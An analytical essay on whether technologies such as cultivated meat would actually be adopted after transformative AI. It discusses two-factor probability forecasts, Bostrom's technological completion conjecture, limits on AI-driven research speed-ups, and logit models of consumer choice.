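# Predicting which technologies will be adopted after transformative AI

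## The stages between a possible technology and a widely used one

Even after transformative AI, an invention will leave the laboratory and spread only if someone sells it and other people want it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, mainly by automating research and most other work. Many people who expect such AI also expect it to deliver almost anything the laws of physics allow, from fusion power to meat grown without animals, and they often speak as if these technologies will therefore be used. Forecasters who agree that a technology will be invented can still disagree widely about whether anyone will sell it or want it.

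Forecasts for cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells in tanks without raising and slaughtering the animal, show this kind of disagreement unusually clearly. In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that someone develops it at about 80%, and thought there might then be a 70% chance that it displaces factory farms, which gives 56% overall. Another writer replied that 80% seemed reasonable but 70% too optimistic. That writer put only a 40% chance on cultivated meat, or some other method that involves no living animals, becoming the majority of meat production once it exists, which gives 32% overall. The gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the second estimate. If both writers were certain that cultivated meat will arrive, the gap would widen to 30 points, because their overall forecasts would be 70% and 40%.

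The two estimates are only roughly comparable. Bentham's Bulldog gave 80% for development "at some point", with or without transformative AI, while the critic assumed both transformative AI and the continued existence of humans as we know them. The outcomes also differ. Factory farms and slaughterhouses kill about 1.4 billion land animals a week by Bentham's Bulldog's count, so at today's volumes cultivated meat could win a bare majority of the market while hundreds of millions of animals were still killed each week. On a literal reading, the critic gave the lower probability to the outcome that is easier to reach, so the real disagreement may be wider than 24 points.

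### One probability made of two

Both writers relied on the same rule:

P(adopted | AI) = P(developed | AI) × P(adopted | developed, AI)

The vertical bar means "given that", and a conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. In 100 imagined futures where transformative AI arrives, cultivated meat exists in 80, and the second factor concerns only those 80. Bentham's Bulldog expects cultivated meat to displace factory farms in 70% of them, or 56 futures, while the critic expects it to win a majority in 40%, or 32 futures. The rule needs only two factors because nobody can adopt a product that does not exist, so the other 20 futures add nothing to either total.

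However, it covers only one technology at a time, and a problem can end in other ways. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a perhaps 60% chance that factory farming eventually ends by any route, only four points above the figure for cultivated meat alone. A reader who expects more from plant-based substitutes or moral persuasion could accept both of the blogger's factors and still give an estimate well above 60%.

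Both factors are conditional on transformative AI, but forecasters easily forget this when estimating the second. For example, Bentham's Bulldog cites a survey result that most people in the United States and Britain say they would try cultivated meat, but only about 13% say they would prefer it to ordinary meat. The respondents have today's incomes, and hardly any of them have eaten cultivated meat. The second factor concerns people who have lived through an economic upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution. They may be far richer, and ordinary meat may be cheaper too. The officials who approve new foods may rely on AI for their decisions or have lost their jobs to it. A forecaster who leaves out AI is instead estimating how a new food would fare in a society like today's, which is easier.

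*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that today's institutions stay mostly in place after artificial general intelligence (AGI), because this makes practical analysis possible. AGI is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and the post uses the term for systems ranging from better than half of skilled adults to better than 99% of them. One commenter objected that "Predicting that nothing will change is still a prediction", and an improbable one if machines can do nearly everyone's job. The reply was that institutions and tastes might persist for a while, since societies could insist that humans make the final decisions and shoppers could still want food they know and trust.

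The commenter is right that an unchanged society is one scenario among several and needs its own probability. But adoption doesn't necessarily become more likely once society changes, since richer people with better tools could also indulge a taste for traditional farming. *The future will be weirder than that* goes much further and denies any plausible middle ground in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. On that view, the second question hardly arises, because whatever replaces the present order will have no farms.

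Some of this dispute is about what "transformative AI" means. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, collected several definitions, which differ on whether the AI must already have changed society. The research organisation Epoch defines it as AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution if it were widely deployed, so a system could qualify while sitting unused in a laboratory. Convergence Analysis's own definition requires that the AI actually cause significant, irreversible changes across society. Under that definition, society has already absorbed one very disruptive technology before the forecast begins, which presumably makes it more likely to absorb the next. AI has to pass through the same stages as other technologies, and Convergence Analysis warns that the date on which someone develops transformative AI is not the date on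 which it transforms society.

### Where technologies stop

A technology is *feasible* if the laws of physics allow it and some design could achieve it, whether or not anyone has found that design. Fusion power plants are at this stage. Fusion powers the sun, and no known law of physics forbids a power station that runs on it, but nobody has yet built one that supplies electricity to customers.

A technology counts as *developed* once a working version exists and someone can produce it, at any cost. A cultivated steak that cost as much as a car would qualify. Equipment that captures carbon dioxide before it leaves a factory's chimney has reached this stage but has spread little since, because polluters have few reasons to pay for it.

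*Deployment* means putting a developed technology into real use, which requires suppliers to offer it and users to adopt it. Better materials for walls, roofs and windows have reached this stage. They work and builders can buy them, but demand remains weak, partly because landlords would pay for them while tenants would get the lower heating bills.

The last stage is *adoption at scale*, when users choose the technology for a large share of the purposes it could serve. Lithium-ion batteries have reached this stage and are in nearly every phone and laptop. "Large" should be defined with a number each time because, as noted earlier, displacing factory farms is different from winning a bare majority of meat production.

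Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path somewhat differently, separating invention (a new method) from innovation (a product that uses it), and adoption from diffusion. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of invention and the AI code editor as an example of innovation. Adoption is a decision by one person, team or firm, and diffusion is the social process through which adoption rises. Separating these two is useful because a product can have thousands of devoted adopters and never spread beyond them.

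Energy has unusually good data on how often technologies stall after development. The International Energy Agency's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) tracks 640 technologies on a scale from first concept to wide deployment. Of the almost 400 designs and components that had not yet reached the market, around 40% have moved up at least one step since 2020. Of those that were already commercially available in 2020, only 20% have moved further. About 115 technologies, almost a fifth of the total, are on the market but not deployed, and almost 80 of them reached that point more than five years ago.

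These figures come from a single sector with long-lived equipment and cautious regulators, and five years is a short time for a power grid to change. The steps on the scale also differ in size, so the 40% and the 20% don't measure the same kind of progress. The agency notes that some technologies stall because they lose out to a better approach or because the problem they were meant to solve goes away, so not every stalled technology is a loss. Still, with 115 technologies finished and unused, it is hard to treat development as the last real obstacle. The successes are also concentrated, with lithium-ion batteries and the technologies they make possible, such as electric vehicles and charging networks, accounting for almost half of the listed technologies that entered large-scale deployment in the past five years.

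Batteries also show that the stages can overlap. Much of their improvement came after they were on sale, as manufacturing experience cut costs and growing demand paid for research. The IEA observes that costs fall fastest in this period. A technology that fails to attract its first customers may therefore never become good or cheap enough to attract the rest. Forecasters will miss this if they assume that development is complete before sales begin.

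### What "AI will solve it" leaves out

*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts an exchange between the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animal welfare. Patel asked whether the aim was to make conditions more tolerable "until AI solves this problem for us". Bollard answered that better technology might make farming even more intensive, and that even excellent meat alternatives would face cultural and political barriers.

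The confusion comes from the word "solve". Solving cultivated meat means finding out how to make it, which is the first factor, while solving factory farming means getting people to stop buying its products, which requires both factors. Someone who is 95% sure that cultivated meat will be solved can become 95% sure that factory farming will be too, without accounting for the chance that people don't adopt the new technology. Even the optimists' utopia, as Open Philanthropy sketches it, includes vast wealth and moral progress alongside the new proteins, and the technology for making those proteins would not produce either.

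*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* breaks the claim that AGI would solve cultivated meat into seven conditions. Someone has to give cultivated meat priority and resources, AGI has to solve the remaining science, and manufacturing has to scale up. Then regulators must move much faster or disappear, governments must reverse their bans, and consumers must accept the product and choose it. Finally, all of this has to happen together and soon enough to matter. The first three conditions mostly concern development, the next three mostly concern adoption, and the seventh concerns both.

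If seven conditions each have an 80% probability, multiplying them gives only about a 21% chance that all are met. But one commenter on the post pointed out that the conditions may be correlated and that none of them is settled permanently, since governments can pass bans and later repeal them. Correlation is a serious concern because multiplication works only if each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions have been met, and a ban would probably be harder to sustain if AI had already made cultivated meat cheap and plentiful. With a long chain of conditions, a forecaster may also assign 80% to each one without much thought, so that the result depends mainly on how many conditions are listed.

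For most technologies, a shorter list of stages is enough. Once a technology exists, its adoption depends first on its price relative to rivals, which AI may also have made cheaper. People and firms must also be willing to use it, since they turn down many things they could afford. Even if they are willing, it may be illegal, and several US states already ban cultivated meat. Finally, adoption takes time, so a forecast for 2050 can differ enormously from a forecast of the eventual outcome, even when everyone agrees on that outcome.

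The people with the most practical need for such forecasts are those deciding whether to spend money on a problem that AI might soon solve. Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) suggests to funders that work on regulation, political strategy and consumer research may become comparatively more important and more neglected as AI shortens the technical timeline. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* also expects AI to speed up the research without ending factory farming by itself. It advises funders to move into an "investment mode", because it expects money to achieve much more later, but to start now on some of the barriers, such as legal bans and the concerns of religious groups.

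The two-factor rule shows why the probability of adoption matters so much. Suppose a funder can raise the probability of either development or adoption by ten points for the same money. On the critic's figures, a technical programme that lifts development from 80% to 90% raises the final probability from 32% to 36%, while a campaign that lifts adoption from 40% to 50% raises it to 40%, twice the gain. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the gains are nearly equal, at seven points for development and eight for adoption. In practice, laboratory work that makes the product tastier or cheaper raises both probabilities. But if AI is going to push the probability of development close to 100% whatever funders do, money spent on development does little except make it happen sooner. How much weight a funder should give this argument depends on whether advanced AI really would develop whatever physics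 allows.

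## The assumption that anything physics allows becomes achievable

The belief that humanity will one day gain every ability physics permits is older than the expectation that AI will do the research. Its best-known form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes that unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom presented this as a bolder version of the expectation that people will eventually obtain most such capabilities. He also allowed that someone might find the idea plausible without thinking it strictly true.

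The EA Forum's reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* has since extended the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow. An earlier version included the words "important basic", which an editor then replaced. Without those words, the conjecture is almost certainly false. Chemists often estimate that about 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in principle serve as drugs, which is more than the number of atoms in the solar system. If learning what each one does in the body counts as a capability, some capabilities will never be achieved.

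### What Bostrom's wording covers

Bostrom gives no test for which capabilities are *important*. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any technology that never arrives as unimportant. Importance can also depend on who is judging. Meat grown without animals matters a great deal to people who object to slaughter, but a society that doesn't object might see it as another way to make a food it already has.

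A *basic capability* is something people can do, while a technology is one way of doing it. Passengers could cross the Atlantic by airship in the 1930s and now do so by aeroplane, so the capability outlasted the first technology for it. The conjecture is only about capabilities. If the relevant capability is making food that tastes like beef without a cow, a good enough plant-based burger would satisfy the conjecture even if nobody ever grew a steak from cells. The conjecture therefore predicts cultivated meat only if growing animal tissue for food is itself a basic capability.

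The phrase *some possible technology* makes the conjecture easier to satisfy, since one workable route is enough. Bostrom also defines technology broadly, to include machines, techniques (such as double-entry bookkeeping), processes and institutions. He uses "possible" to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A machine that needed more platinum than anyone could ever collect would therefore fall outside the conjecture, even if no law of physics forbade its design.

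Finally, research must not *effectively cease*. Extinction would end it, and so might one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which a very stable government uses new surveillance powers to preserve the existing order. A halt in only one field does not violate this condition. Bostrom expects the neglected field to catch up anyway, because better instruments and broader understanding will eventually make the work so easy "that even a tiny effort will succeed". For example, hobbyists now build camera drones that no air force could have built in 1950.

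Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere.

### The case for "eventually"

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which corners fill first, but if they keep pouring, the sand spreads until the whole box is full. Useful knowledge tends to accumulate like this, because each generation starts from what the last one knew and discoveries in one field often help another. But the comparison assumes part of its conclusion, since the box has a finite volume and no internal walls to stop the sand spreading.

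This argument relies largely on long periods of time. If the chance of developing some capability is at least 1% in every century, the chance that someone will have developed it within 500 centuries is above 99%. In a shorter chapter with the same title and year, Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all or only that it will come soon, and suggests they consider periods of up to ten thousand years. It is hard to be confident that any particular problem will stay unsolved for that long.

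Even with unlimited time, a technology is certain to be developed only if its chance of being developed each century doesn't shrink towards zero too fast. Bostrom makes the same point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, where the cycle must eventually break unless the chance of a break shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose the chance of developing a technology is 10% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that anyone ever develops it is then only about 19%. The chance could fall like this if another product met the same need and people lost interest. Research could also end before it succeeds. If each century brings a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance that research stops for good, success comes first only about half the time.

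In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that any physical transformation is achievable, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid it. Unlike Bostrom's conjecture about what people will do, this principle concerns what they could do. If a transformation broke no law and yet remained impossible whatever anyone knew, something would have to prevent it every time, everywhere, and whatever method was tried. That regularity would itself be a law of nature, so the transformation would be forbidden after all.

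This is a good argument against mysterious barriers, such as the idea that living things contain something no engineer could reproduce. It is weaker against ordinary obstacles. A safe might open for only one setting of 256 switches. No law of physics prevents anyone from choosing that setting, and the missing knowledge would fit in a text message, but nobody could find it by searching. A machine that had tried a billion billion settings every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in 10⁴¹ of the possibilities.

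Deutsch could answer that people should drill through the door. That is a fair reply, and like Bostrom's appeal to "some possible technology", it relies on the idea that a capability is hard to block when there are many routes to it. But we have to check case by case whether a second route exists. Deutsch also argues that nobody can predict knowledge that people have yet to create, so his principle doesn't support predictions of when a discovery will happen.

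### A design, a discovery, a factory and a price

When people say that a technology "will be possible", they may mean only that it is feasible, so a working design exists to be found. They may also mean that someone will find the design, that industry could build the technology in large quantities, or that ordinary buyers could afford it. Deutsch's principle supports the claim that a design exists. Bostrom's conjecture is that someone will also find a way to the same capability, but neither idea covers quantities or prices.

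A technology can be achievable without being adopted. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn other metals into gold, a capability that was surely important to them. In 1980 the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues did it by using a particle accelerator to knock protons and neutrons out of bismuth atoms. They made a few thousand atoms of gold, and Seaborg estimated that the method would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce. This result fits the assumption that anything physics allows becomes achievable, but jewellers have never bought gold made this way.

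The gap between finding a design and building it can also be large. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and established physics to study machines that nobody can yet build. Such work may show that a machine would run if it existed without showing how to make the first one with today's tools. Bostrom calls this the bootstrap problem.

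The conjecture also does not predict how people will use technologies. Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that people will use it in a particular way "or even that it will be used at all". In his account, the effects depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on law and culture, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on chance. Some writers hold that economic incentives determine which technologies people use, but that claim needs a separate defence.

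Given all this, the 80% chance that Bentham's Bulldog gave for cultivated meat being developed "at some point" looks fairly modest. Anyone who fully accepted the conjecture and counted growing meat from cells as a basic capability would put the chance at almost 100%, provided research continued. The remaining 20% must reflect doubt about one of those assumptions. A forecast with a deadline calls for more doubt, because the conjecture would still be true if cultivated meat arrived in the year 9000.

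### From "eventually" to "soon after AI"

To predict when a capability will arrive, a forecaster has to add several assumptions to the conjecture. AI must greatly speed up research, and someone must direct it at this particular problem, because neglected capabilities may arrive very late even if the conjecture is true. The remaining work must also be short enough for the speed-up to matter, and the parts other than thinking must not take too long.

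The last condition has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a project needs H years of human thinking and W years of waiting for things to happen in the physical world, one after the other. If AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the project takes

H/s + W years.

If developing a technology takes 15 years of thinking and five of waiting, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 20 years to six and a half, and making it a thousand times faster still leaves just over five. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

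Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and was once a biologist, tried to estimate the size of the overall gain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. That would bring a cure that human scientists would have found by 2090 into the next decade, but a capability 1,000 years away at the human pace would still take a century. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

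Amodei, though a strong optimist about AI, applies the same distinction to mind uploading, the copying of a human brain into software. He thinks it is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social difficulties to delay it beyond the five-to-ten-year period, even with powerful AI.

His case for a tenfold gain rests on how biologists made their most important discoveries. The same few researchers made many of them, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

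The CRISPR example is ambiguous because part of the delay came from a lack of data. Biologists recognised CRISPR's role in immunity only in the mid-2000s, after laboratories had sequenced enough viruses for someone to notice that bacteria carried pieces of viral DNA. A more intelligent biologist in 1990 would have had little data to work with. Amodei says himself that his estimate is a guess, and a sample of famous successes leaves out the problems on which brilliant people made no progress.

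### What intelligence alone may not speed up

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory gains little from more intelligence while it waits for cells to grow. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, the laws of physics, and human constraints such as legislation and habit.

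Some experiments are slow because cells and animals grow at their own pace and materials take time to wear out. AI could run thousands of experiments at once, and Amodei expects a great deal from this, but parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. A problem that needs six consecutive two-month rounds takes a year, however many laboratories work on it. AI could still reduce the number of rounds by designing better experiments and learning more from each, or replace slow animal studies with faster tests on cells. Even then, some results would take decades to confirm. Amodei thinks powerful AI might double the human lifespan within a decade, but notes that nobody might know it yet because people would not have had time to grow old.

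Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose among them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In other fields, the necessary data may already exist and only need better analysis. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and it succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling had not. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether solving a problem requires new observations or a new idea, and the answer may be obvious only afterwards.

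In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days of useful prediction, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. A millionfold improvement adds about 20 days. Many technologies don't need long predictions, though. A pilot cannot foresee every gust but can correct for each one as it comes, and a machine that senses and reacts quickly can keep an unpredictable process within safe limits. Chaos is therefore a much more serious limit on forecasting the weather two months ahead than on keeping a tank of cells at the right temperature.

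**Computational hardness.** For some problems, the amount of computation needed grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger. Mathematicians have proved this for perfect play in chess on ever bigger boards, so even greater intelligence can't avoid this growth. For many practical problems, such as finding the best delivery route, nobody knows whether a fast general method exists. But engineers can usually use a good answer instead of the best one. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without playing perfectly.

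AI can find ways to use less of a scarce raw material or to replace it, but any design that still needs the material is limited by its supply. For example, one common kind of equipment for making hydrogen depends on iridium, and mines produce less than ten tonnes of it a year, mostly as a by-product of platinum. A single device uses very little, so the shortage doesn't prevent development, but it becomes an obstacle when manufacturers want to build millions. AI might discover a catalyst without iridium, but chemists would have to run slow experiments to test how long it lasted.

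Amodei expects most of these limits to hold AI back severely at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them over time, although some physical laws are absolute. This seems right, because each limit blocks a particular method, and it is hard to be confident that no other method exists. But finding another method, testing it and building the tools for it also take time. The replies to the five limits therefore support the conjecture that anything physics allows will eventually be achievable better than they support the claim that it will be achievable soon.

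### A proof and a drug trial

Two events of autumn 2026 show how much the pace depends on the kind of test a result must pass. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. Many of them update only occasionally, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026.

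Checking the proof was just as quick. Written out, it would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). A referee who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years. Alpöge instead released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic.

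Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. The company used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a July statement, Insilico Medicine said its programmes take 12 to 18 months on average to reach a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. The advantage mostly disappears after that point, when "you're moving with the speed of traffic," as the company's chief executive put it (quoted in Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

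The company identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. If AI saved one to three years at the start, as the company's own comparison implies, it shortened the whole process by roughly 10% to 20%. Most of the total time belongs to W in the H/s + W formula.

More intelligence could not have replaced the new trial, because the information it will provide did not yet exist. In the earlier Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the trial was short and had only 71 patients in four groups. The new one will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each to find out whether the benefit is real and lasting, which it may well not be.

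However, biology accounts for less of the delay than it first appears, because only one of the four years is spent waiting to see what happens in a patient's lungs. On the timetable that Proffitt reports, the company expects to enrol its last patient in November 2028, 26 months after the first. It would then follow that patient for 12 months, and analysis, paperwork and the regulator's review would take the remaining ten. The plan calls for about 50 hospitals, each enrolling about one patient every four months. More hospitals could shorten enrolment considerably, if they could find enough people with a fairly rare disease.

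A trial of this design would still take at least about a year, close to the delay Amodei considers compatible with his tenfold speed-up. He points out that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because they worked so well. A much better drug might therefore need a smaller and shorter trial. Researchers could also look for an early sign in the blood that predicts the later state of the lungs, but they would first have to follow patients long enough to show that the prediction was reliable.

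The contrast is limited evidence about future AI. Insilico began with the tools of 2019, which were far weaker than those Alpöge used, and a proof is finished when it is correct, whereas a drug still needs a factory and a doctor willing to prescribe it. But the difference in testing would remain even if the same AI had produced both, because testing the proof took a day of computing, while testing rentosertib takes 320 patients and at least a year. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

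Cultivated meat probably lies between the two. Animal cells in a tank divide about once a day, so a round of experiments may take weeks, and a panel of tasters can judge the result in an afternoon. But someone has to build a tank 100 times larger to learn whether the cells still grow well at that scale.

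## Why a lower price may not win when rivals also get cheaper

Even if AI develops a new technology that factories can make cheaply, buyers will still compare it with its *substitutes*, the other products that meet the same need. The same AI will usually have made those cheaper too. Inventors have long faced this problem. In *On Contriving Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book, Charles Babbage observed that many inventions failed because their first trials went badly, and that even more worked but failed because their makers had paid too little attention to running costs.

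Old products also improve. Just as electric light began to spread in the 1880s, an Austrian chemist invented a glowing mantle that made gas lamps several times brighter, and gas companies kept many of their customers for decades.

AI is likely to help both a new technology and its rivals, because so many industries can use it. Oil Review Middle East's *Transforming oil and gas operations with AI* reports that the International Energy Agency expects AI to lower the cost of supplying oil and gas. The agency also thinks AI could speed up innovation in batteries and solar panels, which compete with oil and gas. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, proven uses of AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. A conventional cement maker could presumably achieve that saving as easily as a start-up with a cleaner process. The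 critic who gave cultivated meat only a 40% chance of winning a majority did so mainly because they expected AI to make ordinary meat cheaper too.

### A model of the choice

Economists often describe a choice between two products with a *logit* model, in which the new product's share of the market is

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Δv + αΔp])).

Here Δv is how much more the average buyer likes the new product, ignoring price, and is negative if they prefer the old one. Δp is how many dollars cheaper the new product is, and α is the weight buyers put on a dollar, which falls as they grow richer. "Exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. When Δv + αΔp is zero, the products split the market evenly. The cheaper or better-liked product doesn't take the whole market, because individual tastes in the model vary around the average.

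The figures in this table are invented. The old product starts at $5 and the new one at $3, but the average buyer likes the new one less.

| Situation | Δv | Δp | α | New product's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1 | $2 | 1 | 73% |
| Buyers become much richer | −1 | $2 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Both products become ten times cheaper | −1 | $0.20 | 1 | 31% |
| Both changes happen | −1 | $0.20 | 0.1 | 27% |
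| Buyers become much richer and the new product is free | −1 | $5 | 0.1 | 38% |

In the second row, the products are unchanged and the new one is still $2 cheaper, but buyers hardly notice $2 any more, so most of them buy the one they like. The share is the same in the third row, but for a different reason. The new product is still 40% cheaper, but 40% is now only 20 cents. Transformative AI could cause both changes, and the new product would then do little better than if the prices were equal.

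The last row shows that the seller can't always fix this with a discount. When α is 0.1, the seller needs a $10 price advantage to win half the market, and undercutting a $5 product by $10 would mean paying people to switch.

A product that people prefer gains from the same changes. If the average buyer likes it more (Δv = 1) but it costs $2 extra, its share rises from 27% to 69% as α falls from 1 to 0.1. Abundance makes price matter less relative to taste, so products that are only cheaper lose share.

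The economist Daniel McFadden, who developed this kind of model, tested it in the 1970s by forecasting demand for BART, a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area, before the trains began to run. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, the official forecast was that 15% of travellers would use BART, McFadden predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. BART's own forecast of passenger numbers for 1975 was 258,500, about twice the actual 131,400 (Access Magazine, 2016).

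The closeness of that forecast was probably partly luck. McFadden had also already fitted such models to travel in Pittsburgh, as he recalled in Access Magazine, and train and bus journeys differ mostly in time and price, which are easy to measure. A forecaster estimating Δv for a food that few people have eaten has much less evidence. The people who chose whether to ride BART also had ordinary incomes, so the test can't show what happens to α when everyone becomes far richer.

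### Do richer buyers care less about price?

The economist Roy Harrod proposed in 1936 that poorer people respond more to price differences, and a change in Swiss monetary policy later let researchers test this. In January 2015 the Swiss central bank unexpectedly stopped holding down the value of the franc, which made imported groceries cheaper relative to Swiss ones. In *Unequal expenditure switching* (2022), Auer, Burstein and colleagues followed the purchases of about 3,300 households and found that poorer ones switched to imports more readily. The elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which relative purchases change when the relative price changes by 1%, was 6.6 for households with an income of 20,000 francs a year and 3 for those with 120,000.

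So six times the income went with slightly less than half the response to price. If α fell in the same proportion in the invented example, from 1 to about 0.45, the new product's share would drop from 73% to 48%. It would lose its majority, but the drop is much smaller than in the second row of the table. Nobody knows how the pattern continues at far higher incomes. A simple extension of the Swiss trend would bring the elasticity to zero somewhere above 500,000 francs, but people with that income surely still respond to some prices.

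The evidence is also mixed. Auer and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found very small differences between rich and poor. They also found small differences with another common statistical method, though they give reasons to distrust that method in Switzerland.

Sangani (2022), in *Markups Across the Income Distribution*, compared what American households paid for groceries in 2007 with the goods' wholesale cost. High-income households paid markups 14 percentage points higher on average, and seven points higher within the same store. Sangani attributes this to the time it takes to look for lower prices, which is worth more to people who earn more. If so, AI could partly reverse the effect, since a shopping assistant could check every store in a second. But the assistant would mostly find the same butter for less. Richer households also spend more on butter relative to margarine, and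 faster searching wouldn't change that preference.

Price may come to matter less even without much growth in incomes. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) estimated logit models for 133 categories of American consumer goods, from cereal to shampoo, and found that demand became about 30% less responsive to price between 2006 and 2019. Changes in income explained little of this. The paper suggests that shoppers may have had less time to spare, since they used half as many coupons and spent about 20% less time shopping for these goods. The trend may not extend to the whole economy, because an earlier study of air travel found that passengers became more sensitive to price between 1999 and 2006.

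Δp is a difference in prices, but forecasts about AI are usually about costs, and the same estimates show that the two can move in opposite directions. The cost of making one more unit fell by about 2.1% a year, yet prices after inflation were 2% higher in 2019 than in 2006, because manufacturers kept the savings. By 2019, about 60% of the price of a typical product was margin above that cost. With that margin, an established company selling a product for $5 could match a newcomer's price of $3 and still cover the $2 cost of making another unit, although it would have less left to pay for factories and advertising. A newcomer may therefore lose its price advantage as soon as it threatens established companies.

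What richer people will want instead is harder to predict. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that they will turn to goods and services whose value depends on the people who provide them. He cites research that attributes over 75% of the historical movement between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21% more. On this view, a cheap technical replacement for something traditional will struggle to find buyers.

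The economist Philip Trammell disagreed in a comment on the essay. He wrote that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet performers receive almost none of today's spending. He argued that this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Today's millionaires may therefore be a poor guide to consumers after transformative AI, just as a medieval lord's habits would have been a poor guide to how a modern office worker spends an evening.

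This seems to me the most serious weakness in any pessimistic use of the model, which treats Δv as fixed.

An AI that can make a product cheaper can often also make it better, and once the average buyer prefers the new product, it spreads faster as people get richer.

### Where a lower price still wins

AI cannot make a method cheaper than the inputs it physically requires. A gas-fired power station has to burn gas, and even the best ones turn only a little over 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, whereas a solar panel needs no fuel. Suppose, again with invented figures, that unavoidable fuel and materials account for $3 of the $5 product's price but only 30 cents of the $3 product's. If AI removed every other cost, the price gap would widen from $2 to $2.70. The cheaper product's share would rise from 73% to 85% with α at 1, but would still be only 33% with α at 0.1, so low unavoidable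 costs help most where buyers still care about money.

Companies usually still care about price, however rich their customers become. A shopper may ignore a 20-cent saving, but the same saving on 100 million units of an ingredient is worth $20 million to a manufacturer. While American shoppers were becoming less sensitive to price, Procter & Gamble was carrying out a savings plan that it expected to cut its annual costs by $3.6 billion in 2019, as Döpper and colleagues note. If customers can't tell the difference, a manufacturer can switch to a cheaper ingredient without persuading them. In the 1980s Coca-Cola and Pepsi replaced the sugar in their American colas with cheaper corn syrup, and people who kept buying cola adopted the new sweetener whether or not they had thought about it. Manufacturers can do this much less often with products that people recognise and have opinions about.

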